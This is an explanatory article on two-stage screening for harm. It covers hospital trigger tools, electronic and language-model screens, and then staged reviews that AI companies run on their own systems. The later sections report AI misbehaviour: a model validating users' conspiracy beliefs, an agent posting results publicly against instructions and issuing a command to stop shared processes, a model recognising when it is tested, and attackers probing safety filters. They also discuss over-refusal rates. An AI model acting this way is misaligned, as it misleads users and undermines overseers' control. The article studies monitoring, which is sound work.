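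Even a separate chart review would favour the GTT, because both depend on the same chart. If a nurse reports that a patient fell and bruised a hip but nobody mentions it in the chart, the expert reviewers can't confirm the injury. It then doesn't count as a detection for the report or as a miss for the GTT. The Japanese test instead checked chart review against accident reports, so poor documentation lowered the chart review's score.

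This bias makes the GTT's 90 percent an overestimate, but it is unlikely to change the ranking. Staff reports would match the GTT's count only if they included about 350 injuries that reviewers could not find in the charts.

Voluntary reports miss most adverse events because they depend on busy staff choosing to write them. Sharek puts the share they capture at 2 to 8 percent of adverse events in hospital. Nurses file far more reports than physicians do, and many staff expect to be punished for reporting. The reports also concentrate on near misses and the most serious incidents, so ordinary complications rarely appear. They are useful for finding out how care goes wrong but poor for measuring trends, because a campaign to encourage reporting can make a hospital look more dangerous when only its staff's willingness to report has changed.

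Billing codes don't depend on volunteers. They are cheap to use, and their standard definitions allow comparisons between hospitals. But the indicators based on them cover only a few kinds of harm, and coders vary in what they record. An injury that physicians describe vaguely may never get a code.

Later research also found that voluntary reports capture few adverse events. *Comparing rates of adverse events detected in incident reporting* (Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies that had applied the GTT and checked the same hospitals' reporting systems. The review covered 22,589 records from six countries, mainly the United States, according to Macquarie University's *Incident rates may be severely under reported*. The GTT detected more than ten times as many adverse events as the reporting systems did. The gap in the three American centres was almost ninetyfold, so no fixed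 multiplier can convert a hospital's reports into a rate of harm. The review also has the same bias as the American comparison, because it starts from the events that the GTT found and counts how many of them staff had reported.

Each detection method can find harm that the others miss. The Health Quality & Safety Commission cites research at one British hospital in which the findings of seven methods overlapped relatively little, and it advises hospitals to use several.

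### Harm that chart review cannot find

A screen-negative sample can correct only for injuries that a full reading of the record would reveal, because the physicians who review the sample read the same pages. An injury may be missing from the record because clinicians didn't recognise it or didn't want to document it. In the Japanese test, the records inadequately described 2 of the 28 reported events, or 7 percent. If 7 percent of all harm in the worked example were undocumented, the screen's sensitivity to harm would be about 75 percent instead of 81. The undocumented share could be larger, since nobody has a complete list of undocumented injuries.

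Omitted care is hard to detect even under definitions that include it. Most triggers are events, such as a drug order or an abnormal result. When a doctor fails to order a test, there is no result to notice. The GTT excludes omissions, but Hibbert, Molloy, Hooper and colleagues (2016), in *The application of the Global Trigger Tool*, suggest modifying the tool to capture them. That would require new triggers and training as well as a new definition. The Swedish researchers counted omissions under both methods, yet the GTT team still overlooked a fracture that the doctors had detected late.

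Missed diagnoses are a particularly difficult kind of omission to find, because the people who write the record believe the wrong diagnosis. If a patient with a pulmonary embolism goes home with a diagnosis of muscle strain, the notes will describe chest pain, an examination and a painkiller, all of which fit a strained muscle. Only a later record or an autopsy would reveal the error, and hospitals perform few autopsies and do not choose the cases at random. Hibbert and colleagues note that staff under-report diagnostic errors too, so voluntary reports will not supply all the missing cases. Electronic triggers that link successive visits can find some of these errors.

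Reviewers can find harm that appears after discharge only if the patient returns and the reviewers read the later notes. The Swedish teams searched inpatient and outpatient notes from the 30 days after discharge, so they could count a blood clot that doctors treated without readmitting the patient. They would usually have missed a wound infection that a family doctor treated elsewhere. Hospitals could ask patients, though patients may not know whether a symptom comes from their treatment or their disease.

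Brennan and colleagues counted injuries from earlier care that were first discovered during the sampled admission, to make up for injuries from that admission that would be discovered only later. This works for a state-wide rate if the two groups are about the same size, but it misses injuries that never lead to a hospital stay. It also doesn't help a hospital that is shortening its stays, because more of its patients' infections and clots will appear at home. The hospital's measured rate of harm may then fall even if its care is no safer.

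## Automating the screen, and perhaps the judgement

In the earlier cost example, first-stage reviewers accounted for 90 percent of the hours, and most of the records they read contained no adverse event. A hospital with electronic records can automate much of that search. An electronic trigger, or e-trigger, is a database query that looks for a set pattern, such as an order for an antidote. The intensive-care study *Supratherapeutic drug concentration triggers* looked for drug levels above the intended range. An e-trigger can cover every patient instead of ten a fortnight, and it can run while there is still time to help the patient. It can also link separate visits to find missed diagnoses. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* gives the example of unexpected return visits to an emergency department.

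### Building and testing an electronic trigger

A trigger that depends on one number is easy to program. For an INR above 6, the query needs only the test's code, the result and the date. An unplanned return to surgery is harder, because the database may show two operations without showing whether the second was planned. A nurse can usually tell from the notes, but a programmer has to find a substitute, such as a second operation within a week that nobody had booked before the first. In *Comparison of traditional trigger tool to data warehouse based screening*, O'Leary, Devisetty and colleagues wrote 51 queries based on 33 traditional triggers.

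The query then needs two tests. One compares its results with those of a person looking for the same trigger, which reveals programming faults, such as a naloxone search that omits a brand name. In the other, clinicians judge whether care harmed the flagged patients. This reveals clinical false alarms, such as naloxone given for a heroin overdose. The team can remove some false alarms by adding exclusions, such as ignoring naloxone given in the first hours after arrival. But that exclusion would also miss a patient who received too much morphine in the emergency department, so the team should test the revised query on new records.

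*Development and Validation of a Trigger Tool for Identifying Drug-Related Emergency Department Visits* describes an unusually thorough test. The researchers chose 28 triggers using the literature and three rounds of expert discussion, then applied them to 66,564 emergency visits at four hospitals. Two experts reviewed a random quarter of the flagged visits and a random quarter of the unflagged ones. The unflagged sample contained about 11,000 records, which most studies would not have reviewed. The triggers had a sensitivity of 77.7 percent, a specificity of 70.4 percent and a PPV of 14.0 percent.

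The triggers flagged 21,268 visits in six months. At that PPV, about 18,300 of them were false alarms, far more than any review team could read. Once software screens every record, the reviewers' time limits the search, and the hospital has to decide which flags to review.

### The care-escalation trigger

One solution is to search only patients in whom a flag is likely to mean harm. In *An electronic trigger based on care escalation to identify preventable adverse events*, Bhise, Sittig and colleagues (2017) searched 88,428 hospitalisations in a large health system for escalations of care, defined as a transfer to intensive care or a call for the rapid response team within 15 days of admission. They found 887 and kept only those in younger patients with few other illnesses, which left 92 records. Two physicians independently reviewed all 92 and identified preventable adverse events in 41,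 a PPV of 44.6 percent.

Of the 41 events, 24 were drug injuries and seven were diagnostic errors. The rest were falls, complications of procedures and infections.

Bhise and colleagues expected the restriction to help because illness is a less likely explanation for a sudden decline in a young, otherwise healthy patient. An elderly woman with heart failure and kidney disease may need intensive care however well the staff treat her, but a mistake in care is a more plausible cause when a healthy man of 35 needs it after a routine admission. Preventable harm should be more common among the escalations that remain, which raises the PPV. The 44.6 percent counts only preventable events, so it is better than it looks beside the GTT's average of 54.5 percent.

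Because of the restriction, nobody reviewed the other 795 escalations. If 6 percent of those involved a preventable event, the restriction excluded more events than the trigger found. Older patients with several illnesses are also the most easily injured by errors. Reviewing a random sample of the 795 would have provided an estimate of how many preventable events the restriction excluded.

The trigger also can't detect harm that never leads to an escalation. At the Harvard study's rate of 3.7 percent, about 3,300 of the 88,428 hospitalisations would have involved an adverse event. Even if only a quarter of those were preventable, the 41 would be about 5 percent of the preventable events. A hospital could use this trigger to find cases worth studying, but not to estimate how often it harms patients.

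The PPV is also inexact, because the physicians disagreed about 19 of the 92 charts (79 percent agreement, kappa 0.573). How they settled those 19 could have moved the PPV by several percentage points in either direction.

### The Emergency Department Trigger Tool

Another solution is to keep every patient eligible and rank the records. Griffey, Schneider and Todorov (2020), in *The emergency department trigger tool*, started with 97 candidate triggers. After reviewers read a sample of charts, the team kept the 30 triggers that were found to be associated with harm, meaning that adverse events were more common in records with the trigger than without it. A trigger no better than chance, like the normal pathology report on the Canadian paediatric list, fails this test whatever its PPV.

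With 97 candidates, though, a few triggers will seem to predict harm by chance. The team therefore repeated the analysis on 3,724 new records from an emergency department, a step that neither paediatric team took with its final list. Of the 30 triggers, 24 predicted harm again. The team also added five that had been marginal or untested before, making 29.

In the new sample, 10 percent of the records with any of these triggers contained an adverse event, compared with 1.1 percent of records with none. The share rose with the number of triggers, to 14 percent of records with at least four (the top tenth of visits) and 28 percent of records with at least eight (the top hundredth). When the team gave more weight to the triggers that predicted harm best, the shares for the top tenth and top hundredth of visits rose to 18 and 38 percent.

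In *Multicenter Trial of the Emergency Department Trigger Tool for Adverse Event Detection*, Griffey, Schneider and colleagues (2025) then tested the tool at three academic centres. Software screened 452,719 records and found at least one trigger in 187,345. The researchers selected 8,996 records for review, about 3,000 from each centre, to balance those with few triggers and those with many. Reviewers found adverse events in 44.3 percent of these visits.

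More than half of the events had already happened when the patient arrived. Events that occurred in the emergency department itself appeared in 18.4 to 22.8 percent of the reviewed visits, depending on the centre. For these events, the area under the curve was 78 percent, which is the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen visit with such an event above a randomly chosen visit without one. A random ranking would score 50 percent.

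The researchers deliberately oversampled records with many triggers, so neither the 44.3 percent nor the lower figures are rates of harm. A hypothetical department with 100,000 visits shows how much these figures can differ from the actual rate.

| Triggers in the record | Visits | Share with an adverse event | Visits with an event | Records reviewed | Events found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 1% | 600 | 0 | 0 |
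| 1 to 3 | 30,000 | 6% | 1,800 | 1,000 | 60 |
| 4 to 7 | 9,000 | 12% | 1,080 | 1,000 | 120 |
| 8 or more | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3.8% | 3,780 | 3,000 | 480 |

The reviewers find an event in 16 percent of the records they read, about four times the true rate of 3.8 percent. Weighting each group by its size corrects most of the error and gives 3.2 percent. The rest of the gap comes from the 600 events in records without a trigger, so the reviewers also need to sample those records. If they read only the records with eight or more triggers, they would find an event in 30 percent of them, but they would see only 300 of the 3,780 visits with harm.

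At the three centres, 265,374 visits had no trigger. If 1.1 percent of them involved an adverse event, as in the earlier sample, that would be about 2,900 visits, more than the roughly 1,900 in which reviewers found an event that had occurred in the department.

Enriched sampling is still a sensible way to find cases to learn from. In the earlier work, the types and severity of events were similar regardless of how the team selected records, so a department that reads only high-yield records probably doesn't get a distorted idea of what goes wrong.

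### Algorithms that read the whole record

The triggers so far mostly use structured data, such as test results, orders and transfers, but many injuries appear only in the notes. Natural language processing lets software search the notes, and machine learning uses records that people have labelled to find the patterns that indicate harm.

Southern, Cheligeer and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of EMR-based algorithms for Adverse Event Detection*, used both on the electronic records of a Canadian hospital. They compared 17 algorithms for particular kinds of harm, and one for any adverse event, with a review of 10,939 charts. The algorithm for any adverse event had a sensitivity of 63 percent, a specificity of 94 percent and a PPV of 72 percent. These figures are consistent with one another, given that 2,069 (19 percent) of the 10,659 patients whose charts the researchers could link to discharge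 data had an adverse event.

At those rates, the software would flag about 1,800 of the 10,659 charts. Physicians would confirm harm in about 1,300 of them, and the software would miss about 770 other patients with harm. The list is much shorter than the GTT's average sensitivity and specificity would produce, but it leaves out more than a third of the injured patients. That is still clearly better than the Irish hospital coding data, which identified 38 percent. The software's overall accuracy is 87.6 percent, but software that never flagged anyone would be correct for about 81 percent of patients.

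Single kinds of harm are harder for algorithms to detect reliably. The rarest kind affected 0.2 percent of patients. Even if an algorithm found every such case and had the highest specificity the researchers report (96 percent), about 19 of every 20 flags would be false positives.

### Language models as the screen

A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question about a note without training on labelled examples of that question. Cheligeer, Southern and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions*, tried this for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Six nurses had reviewed the charts of 10,066 patients in Calgary and found 40 whose embolism was an adverse event. Embolisms present on admission or unrelated to care did not count, so the models had to judge timing and cause as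 well as recognise the diagnosis.

The researchers tested four freely available models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Phi-3 Medium. A patient's notes had a median length of about 17,000 words, so software first divided them into short passages. One version kept passages containing keywords such as "blood clot" or "thrombosis", which left a median of about 6,900 words. The other kept the passages closest in meaning to a set of example sentences, which left about 200 words. The model then answered yes or no and gave a reason. Some runs also included the main facts from the discharge summary.

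The table compares the results of using keywords and the discharge summary with those of a simple search of diagnosis codes. The number of flags is calculated from the sensitivity and PPV.

| Screen | Cases found, of 40 | Approximate flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 285 | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 244 | 14% |
| Gemma 7B | 35 | 209 | 17% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 20 | 131 | 15% |
| Diagnosis codes | about 6 | 16 | 38% |

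Cheligeer and colleagues highlight Gemma because it had the highest F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity with equal weight. Mistral was the better choice for a first-stage screen, because reviewers would find five more embolisms by reading about 75 more charts. The abstract also reports a sensitivity of 87.5 to 100 percent for all four models, but this range leaves out Phi-3's results with keywords (50 and 55 percent).

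The published 95 percent confidence interval for Mistral's sensitivity is 100 to 100 percent. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling the same 40 cases, and because the model had missed none of them, the interval could not show any uncertainty. A model with a true sensitivity of 93 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding all 40.

Almost all the errors were false alarms. The models classified old clots as current, suspected embolisms as confirmed, and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) as an embolism. They also counted anticoagulants given to prevent clots as evidence of a clot, a mistake that a nurse who knows the ward would rarely make. Other cases were uncertain for people too, because some patients received treatment for a suspected embolism that nobody confirmed. The nurses counted these cases as negative.

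Studies of cancer drugs show a similar pattern. Immune checkpoint inhibitors help the immune system attack a tumour, but the immune system may then attack healthy organs too, such as the skin, bowel or lungs. Zitu, Manne and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 studies in *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, including one that compared a language model with diagnosis codes. The model had a sensitivity of about 95 percent and a specificity of about 94 percent, but a PPV of only about 15 percent. Those figures imply that about 1 percent of the encounters involved a reaction, which is rare enough to explain the low PPV.

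*irAE-GPT* (2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 442 patients from three institutions. The models again had fairly high sensitivity and specificity but only moderate PPVs. Rarity explains less of the result here, since pneumonitis, the most common reaction, affected 64 patients (14 percent). The researchers suspect the models were biased towards predicting too many reactions. GPT-4o did best overall. The models often recognised a condition but failed to work out from the text whether the checkpoint inhibitor had caused it. For example, a patient on one of these drugs can get colitis from an infection, and a screen that flags every case of colitis will wrongly count it as a drug reaction.

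Finding a reaction that the notes name is much easier. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review from August 2026, cites a study in which GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 0.921 at picking out mentions of drug reactions in text. Picking out mentions is useful for a first-stage screen, but it doesn't determine whether the patient was harmed.

### Can software judge causation?

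Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, tested the causal judgement separately. They took 55 reports of suspected drug reactions from the US Food and Drug Administration's database, most involving several drugs. Three experts judged whether each of 337 drugs in these reports had caused the event, using the World Health Organization's categories, mainly "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", and the majority decided. The experts agreed well (kappa 0.762), but only after training. In a first pilot, their agreement fell short of the researchers' target, and they had to discuss how to interpret the criteria.

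The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried six ways of prompting each. The table shows each model's result with its best prompt, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which another prompt had a kappa 0.001 higher.

| Model | Kappa with the experts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.640 | 80% |
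| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.514 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.495 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.435 | 66% |

The experts judged 61 percent of the drugs an unlikely cause, so a program that always answered "unlikely" would have been 61 percent accurate. Three of the four models did only modestly better. The gap between models and experts may also be wider than the difference in kappas, because the models were compared with a majority vote, which is usually more reliable than any one expert, while the experts' kappa of 0.762 measures agreement between individuals.

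The models did worst on borderline cases. When the experts chose "possible", Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed only 28 percent of the time. It answered "unlikely" in 41 percent of those assessments and "probable" in 32 percent. The patient with lung disease who stopped breathing after morphine would be a borderline case.

Ha and colleagues suggest using models to sort reports and having experts carefully review those the models classify as "possible". By their figures, this would miss most of the difficult cases, because the best model put 72 percent of the reports that experts judged "possible" into another category. Running the model several times and looking for disagreement wouldn't help much either, because its answers were very similar over five runs (kappa 0.915), so it mostly repeated its mistakes.

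The reports were also easier to read than hospital charts. The researchers chose reports with complete dates for every drug and arranged the facts in a standard format, so the models didn't have to find them in long notes. But the experts had no more information than the models, and a physician with the whole chart might have resolved some of the "possible" cases.

Severity is difficult for the models too. Zitu and colleagues describe a GPT-4 classifier that assigned chemotherapy side effects to general classes with 82 to 86 percent accuracy but was less accurate when choosing an exact grade from 0 to 4. They found grading less reliable than detection across their 19 studies.

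### Reviewers with a model's help

A model that judges causation poorly on its own may still help a person judge it. *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this on skin reactions to checkpoint inhibitors, which are hard to tell apart from other rashes. The software searched each patient's notes for relevant passages. GPT-4o then proposed a yes or no answer and checked it in response to a second prompt. The reviewer saw the answer with the supporting passages and could accept or change it.

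Two trained reviewers used the software on the records of 160 patients, and two others reviewed records without it. None of the four was a dermatologist. The researchers compared the reviewers' answers with those of one dermatologist who specialises in cancer patients.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79% | 91% |
| Specificity | 87% | 92% |
| PPV | 76% | 86% |
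| Agreement between the two reviewers | 76.5% | 92.6% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The higher kappa is the weakest evidence of improvement because both assisted reviewers saw the same recommendation. If they had accepted it every time, their kappa would have been 1, no matter how often the model was wrong. GTT physicians face the same anchoring problem when they read the nurses' summary.

The comparison with the dermatologist is better evidence, because reviewers who copied a wrong answer from GPT-4o would still disagree with the dermatologist. In a separate test on 100 patients, GPT-4o alone had a sensitivity of 82 percent and a specificity of 88 percent, both lower than the assisted reviewers achieved. The reviewers therefore seem to have corrected some of its mistakes, though the two tests may have differed in difficulty. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B all did worse overall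 on the same 100 patients, and Qwen found only 23 percent of the reactions.

With only two people in each group, the assisted pair may simply have been better reviewers. Lu and colleagues could have separated the model's effect from the reviewers' skill by having each pair review half the records with the model and half without. A second dermatologist would also have shown how much specialists disagree about the same rashes. That disagreement limits how accurate any reviewer can appear.

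Lu and colleagues' results are compatible with the causation failures in *irAE-GPT* and in Ha and colleagues' study. In those studies the model had to decide alone, while in Lu and colleagues' study it gathered the evidence and a trained person decided. For now, that approach has better support than letting software make the harm determination. This could change, since GPT-4o is older than the models Ha and colleagues tested, and even those had trouble mainly with close calls. But neither study tested whether a model could judge if better care would have prevented the injury.

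A hospital can check for anchoring by having reviewers score some charts before they see the model's answer, and by including a few charts with a deliberately wrong recommendation and counting how often reviewers accept it.

Lu and colleagues report that assistance cut review time by about half, but the caption to the published chart gives 15 minutes without the model and 10 with it, a reduction of a third. The reviewers estimated their own times in a survey after the study. Even a reduction of a third would matter more in an automated system than in the GTT, where physicians account for only a tenth of the hours, because almost all the remaining work is in the second stage if software does the first. For 373 flagged records, a cut from 15 to 10 minutes each would reduce that work from 93 hours to 62.

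## Staged reviews of AI systems and what they found

AI companies use staged review to examine their own systems' output. A cheap model reads everything, and a more expensive model or a person judges what it flags. As with a chart review, readers need to know how many items went in, how many the screen flagged, how many the second stage confirmed, and whether anyone checked the unflagged items.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

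In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,499,397 Claude conversations drawn at random from one week of consumer use in December 2025. Claude is an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked.

The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not their own, or acting against their own values. They call this disempowerment. In one pattern, Claude told users that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them. In another, Claude wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word, and the users kept returning for more.

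Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened the conversations and discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three measured the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. The other four covered circumstances that might make distortion more likely: attachment to the assistant, dependence on it, treating it as an authority, and personal vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

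When the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that distortion had occurred. For example, some users regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted.

The table gives counts for the false-belief scale. The 7,200 figure comes from the researchers' analysis of common patterns, and the last two counts are calculated from published percentages.

| Stage | Conversations | Share of sample |
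|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 1,499,397 | 100% |
| Forwarded by Haiku | 110,233 | 7.35% |
| Moderate or severe potential for false beliefs | about 7,200 | 0.48% |
| Severe potential | about 1,140 | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | about 720 | 0.048% |

Opus therefore found at least moderate potential for false beliefs in about 6.5 percent of the forwarded conversations. The positive predictive value for all seven scales together would be higher, because many conversations qualified on another scale. Severe vulnerability alone appeared in roughly 5,000 conversations, or about one in 300 of all conversations.

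Potential for distortion is a risk of harm, like an INR above 6 in a patient who never bleeds. Only the last row of the table comes close to what a hospital would call harm, and even there no person confirmed it. The researchers had models do the reading to protect users' privacy.

The figure in the last row could be too low, because a user who acts on bad advice may never return to the conversation to mention it. It could also be too high, because the researchers refined this part of the classification on only a handful of genuine cases. They argue that they would have noticed frequent false positives while scanning the larger dataset. But if Opus wrongly flagged signs of adopted beliefs in 5 percent of the conversations without them, more than 300 of the 720 would be false positives.

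Opus found no conversation in which a user had actually adopted a distorted value judgement. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the researchers had no real example to test whether Opus could recognise one.

### Testing what Haiku missed

Sharma and colleagues also measured how often the screen missed cases, which many trigger tool studies do not do. They ran both models on 5,000 conversations from Claude's user feedback data. Haiku excluded 78.4 percent of them, so Opus rated about 3,900 conversations that it would not normally have received.

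Haiku had excluded 12.07 percent of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, so the screen's sensitivity for those conversations was about 88 percent. It excluded a larger share of the mild conversations, so most of the cases it missed were less serious.

The exclusion rate was 11.70 percent for the three distortion scales and 9.01 percent for the four circumstances. The combined rate can be higher than both because conversations that qualify in both groups, which Haiku rarely excluded, count only once in the total.

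If the same sensitivity applied to the main sample, the true number of moderate and severe conversations would be about 14 percent higher than the number Opus found. But the test conversations were a different mix. Haiku forwarded 21.6 percent of them, compared with 7.35 percent of the main sample. A sample of the 1.39 million conversations that Haiku screened out of the main study would have been better evidence. If only 0.1 percent of the excluded conversations were moderate or severe, Haiku missed about 1,400.

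The test also treats Opus's ratings as the truth, so a harmful pattern that neither model recognises doesn't count as a miss. The Harvard study's check of its own screeners had the same gap. Opus's false positives among the excluded conversations have the opposite effect, making Haiku look less sensitive than it is.

To check Opus, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus's ratings matched the person's exactly 74 percent of the time and were within one level 96 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings matched exactly slightly more often (76 percent) but were within one level only 90 percent of the time, so the researchers chose Opus.

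Agreement within one level is an easy test on a four-level scale. If the person's ratings were spread evenly over the levels, a program that always answered "mild" would pass 75 percent of the time. A one-level difference can also decide whether a conversation counts, because the published rates include only conversations rated "moderate" or higher. Similarly, when one physician scores causation at 3 and another at 4, that one-point difference can decide whether an event counts.

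Only one person rated the conversations, so the check can't measure how often two people would agree about them. All 50 conversations were in English, and the researchers deliberately included many that an earlier classifier had rated severe. Opus's accuracy on this sample is therefore a poor guide to its PPV in ordinary use, where severe cases are rare.

The rate of harm also depends heavily on the subject of the conversation. Opus rated the potential for distortion as moderate or severe in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40 percent of use. A company that reviewed only conversations about relationships would confirm a far larger share of its flags with the same models.

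In the feedback data, the rate of moderate or severe ratings rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The same model rated the whole period, so it couldn't become stricter from year to year, as hospital reviewers can. But the people who give feedback may have changed, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any particular version of Claude.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. OpenAI monitors the ones its staff use. In March 2026, IT Brief UK reported the company's results from the first five months of monitoring, which covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate-severity alert, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. No real session triggered the highest level, intended for rare and serious behaviour such as scheming, in which an AI system works towards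 hidden aims of its own.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor sent at most one session in 20,000 to human reviewers. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from deliberate tests by staff, so to calculate a PPV, OpenAI would have to exclude the tests and count how many of the remaining alerts its reviewers upheld.

OpenAI says, as evidence about misses, that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, and others nobody had reported. This is weak evidence of high sensitivity because people mostly report what they notice, and a monitor will probably flag the same things.

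Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1,000 sessions. The misbehaviour is obvious in 100 of them, such as deleting a colleague's files, and subtle in the other 900, such as skipping a test without saying so. A monitor flags all 100 obvious cases and 270 of the subtle ones. Employees report 20 cases, all of them obvious. The monitor has flagged every reported case and 350 others, but it has missed 630 of the 1,000.

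A small number of reports also limits how precisely sensitivity can be estimated. Even if the reported cases were typical of all misbehaviour, detecting ten out of ten would show only that sensitivity is at least 74 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

Users may also like the behaviour a review is meant to find. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so a company that waited for complaints would hear about few of these conversations.

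### Failures that the earlier tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when staff began using a model that could work alone for very long periods, it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one case it posted results on a public website despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI paused access to the model.

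Part of the problem was that many safety controls check one action at a time. Each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the session as it develops and can pause the session until the user has checked it. Electronic triggers that link a patient's successive visits serve a similar purpose.

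To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and reviewers judged all the misses to be low in severity. This is better evidence than a comparison with employee reports because OpenAI already knew that these situations could lead to misbehaviour. However, the model did not necessarily repeat the same actions. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the test could not show how well they would detect a new kind of failure.

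The severity ratings are also open to question. In one low-severity miss, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a shared computing system, but the command timed out and did nothing. Griffin and Resar would count no harm, since none occurred. But a monitor is supposed to stop dangerous actions before they succeed, and for that purpose the command was a serious error.

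A smaller review combined a monitor with human reading. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to the safety report OpenAI published with the model, METR used a monitor based on a smaller model, o4-mini, to check 789 runs for sandbagging (deliberately performing poorly on a test) and found no clear evidence of it.

When METR's staff inspected runs themselves, they found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. The monitor was meant to detect sandbagging, and this behaviour isn't sandbagging, so the monitor had not necessarily missed anything. But a model that can recognise a test is better able to sandbag, and METR would not have learned from the monitor's result alone that GPT-5 could recognise tests.

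If a monitor that catches every case of sandbagging finds none in 789 runs, sandbagging could still occur in up to about 0.4 percent of similar runs. If the monitor catches only half the cases, that upper limit rises to about 0.8 percent.

### Filters that block misuse

Some staged reviews determine within seconds whether a user receives an answer. AI companies use them to block help with biological weapons and similar dangers. The first stage only forwards suspicious exchanges for a closer check, so it can produce many false alarms without causing many harmless requests to be refused.

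The main obstacle is cost, since the filter has to check all traffic. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 percent to the cost of running Sonnet. At Anthropic in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a cheaper first stage in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. One candidate was a probe, a simple formula that calculates a danger score from numbers the main model has already produced while processing the prompt, so it adds almost no computation.

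They calculate the average computation per prompt as a hospital would calculate the cost of two-stage chart review, by multiplying the second stage's computation by the fraction of prompts forwarded and adding the first stage's. They count only harmless prompts, because they assume that harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic. For illustration, they assume that the probe uses 0.1 percent of the main model's computation and that the largest second-stage classifier uses 100 percent. If the probe forwards 5 percent of prompts, the total is 5.1 percent, about a twentieth of the computation needed to run the large classifier on every prompt.

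The best two-stage systems cut costs by more than 90% without a significant loss of performance. Some did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage removed many prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged and few that it would have correctly flagged.

The test set contained about 6,500 dangerous prompts. About 2,500 came from people who had tried to defeat an earlier set of classifiers. The researchers included these prompts only if another classifier had judged the resulting answer harmful, so the test excluded any harmful answers that this classifier missed.

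Nobody had yet tried to defeat the new system itself, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that such attempts could change the results. A patient's record doesn't adapt to the trigger list, but a person seeking dangerous information can keep trying until a weak first stage passes the request, which then never reaches the stronger classifier.

### What the cheaper filter costs and refuses

Anthropic next built a cascade for real use and paid testers to attack it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. In the table, a serious gap is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

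| System | Relative computing cost | Real queries refused | Serious gaps per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate checks of prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

In the third system, the small classifier screened everything and forwarded about 10 percent. As in the GTT example, the first stage accounted for most of the cost, about 77 percent. The system cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier, but a newer second-stage model alone accounted for a threefold reduction, so only part of the saving came from the cascade itself. Replacing the small classifier with a probe removed most of the remaining cost.

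Anthropic ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, starting in December 2025. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe forwarded about 5,500 to the classifier, and the system flagged about 50 for refusal. For forwarded exchanges, the final score weighted the probe at 55 percent and the classifier at 45 percent. A similar chart review would average the nurse's and physician's opinions instead of letting the physician decide. Averaging worked well because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

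The original version of these classifiers required 23 percent more computation and refused 0.38 percent of real queries. If the previous generation in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' table also added 23 percent, the final system adds less than 1 percent. The final system refused 0.05 percent of queries, about a third less than the previous generation's 0.073 percent, though Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare it with the original 0.38 percent. Both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one.

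The system refused 50 in every 100,000 exchanges, so wrongful refusals made up at most 0.05 percent of all traffic. Not every refusal is wrongful, and only a review of the refused exchanges would show how many were mistakes.

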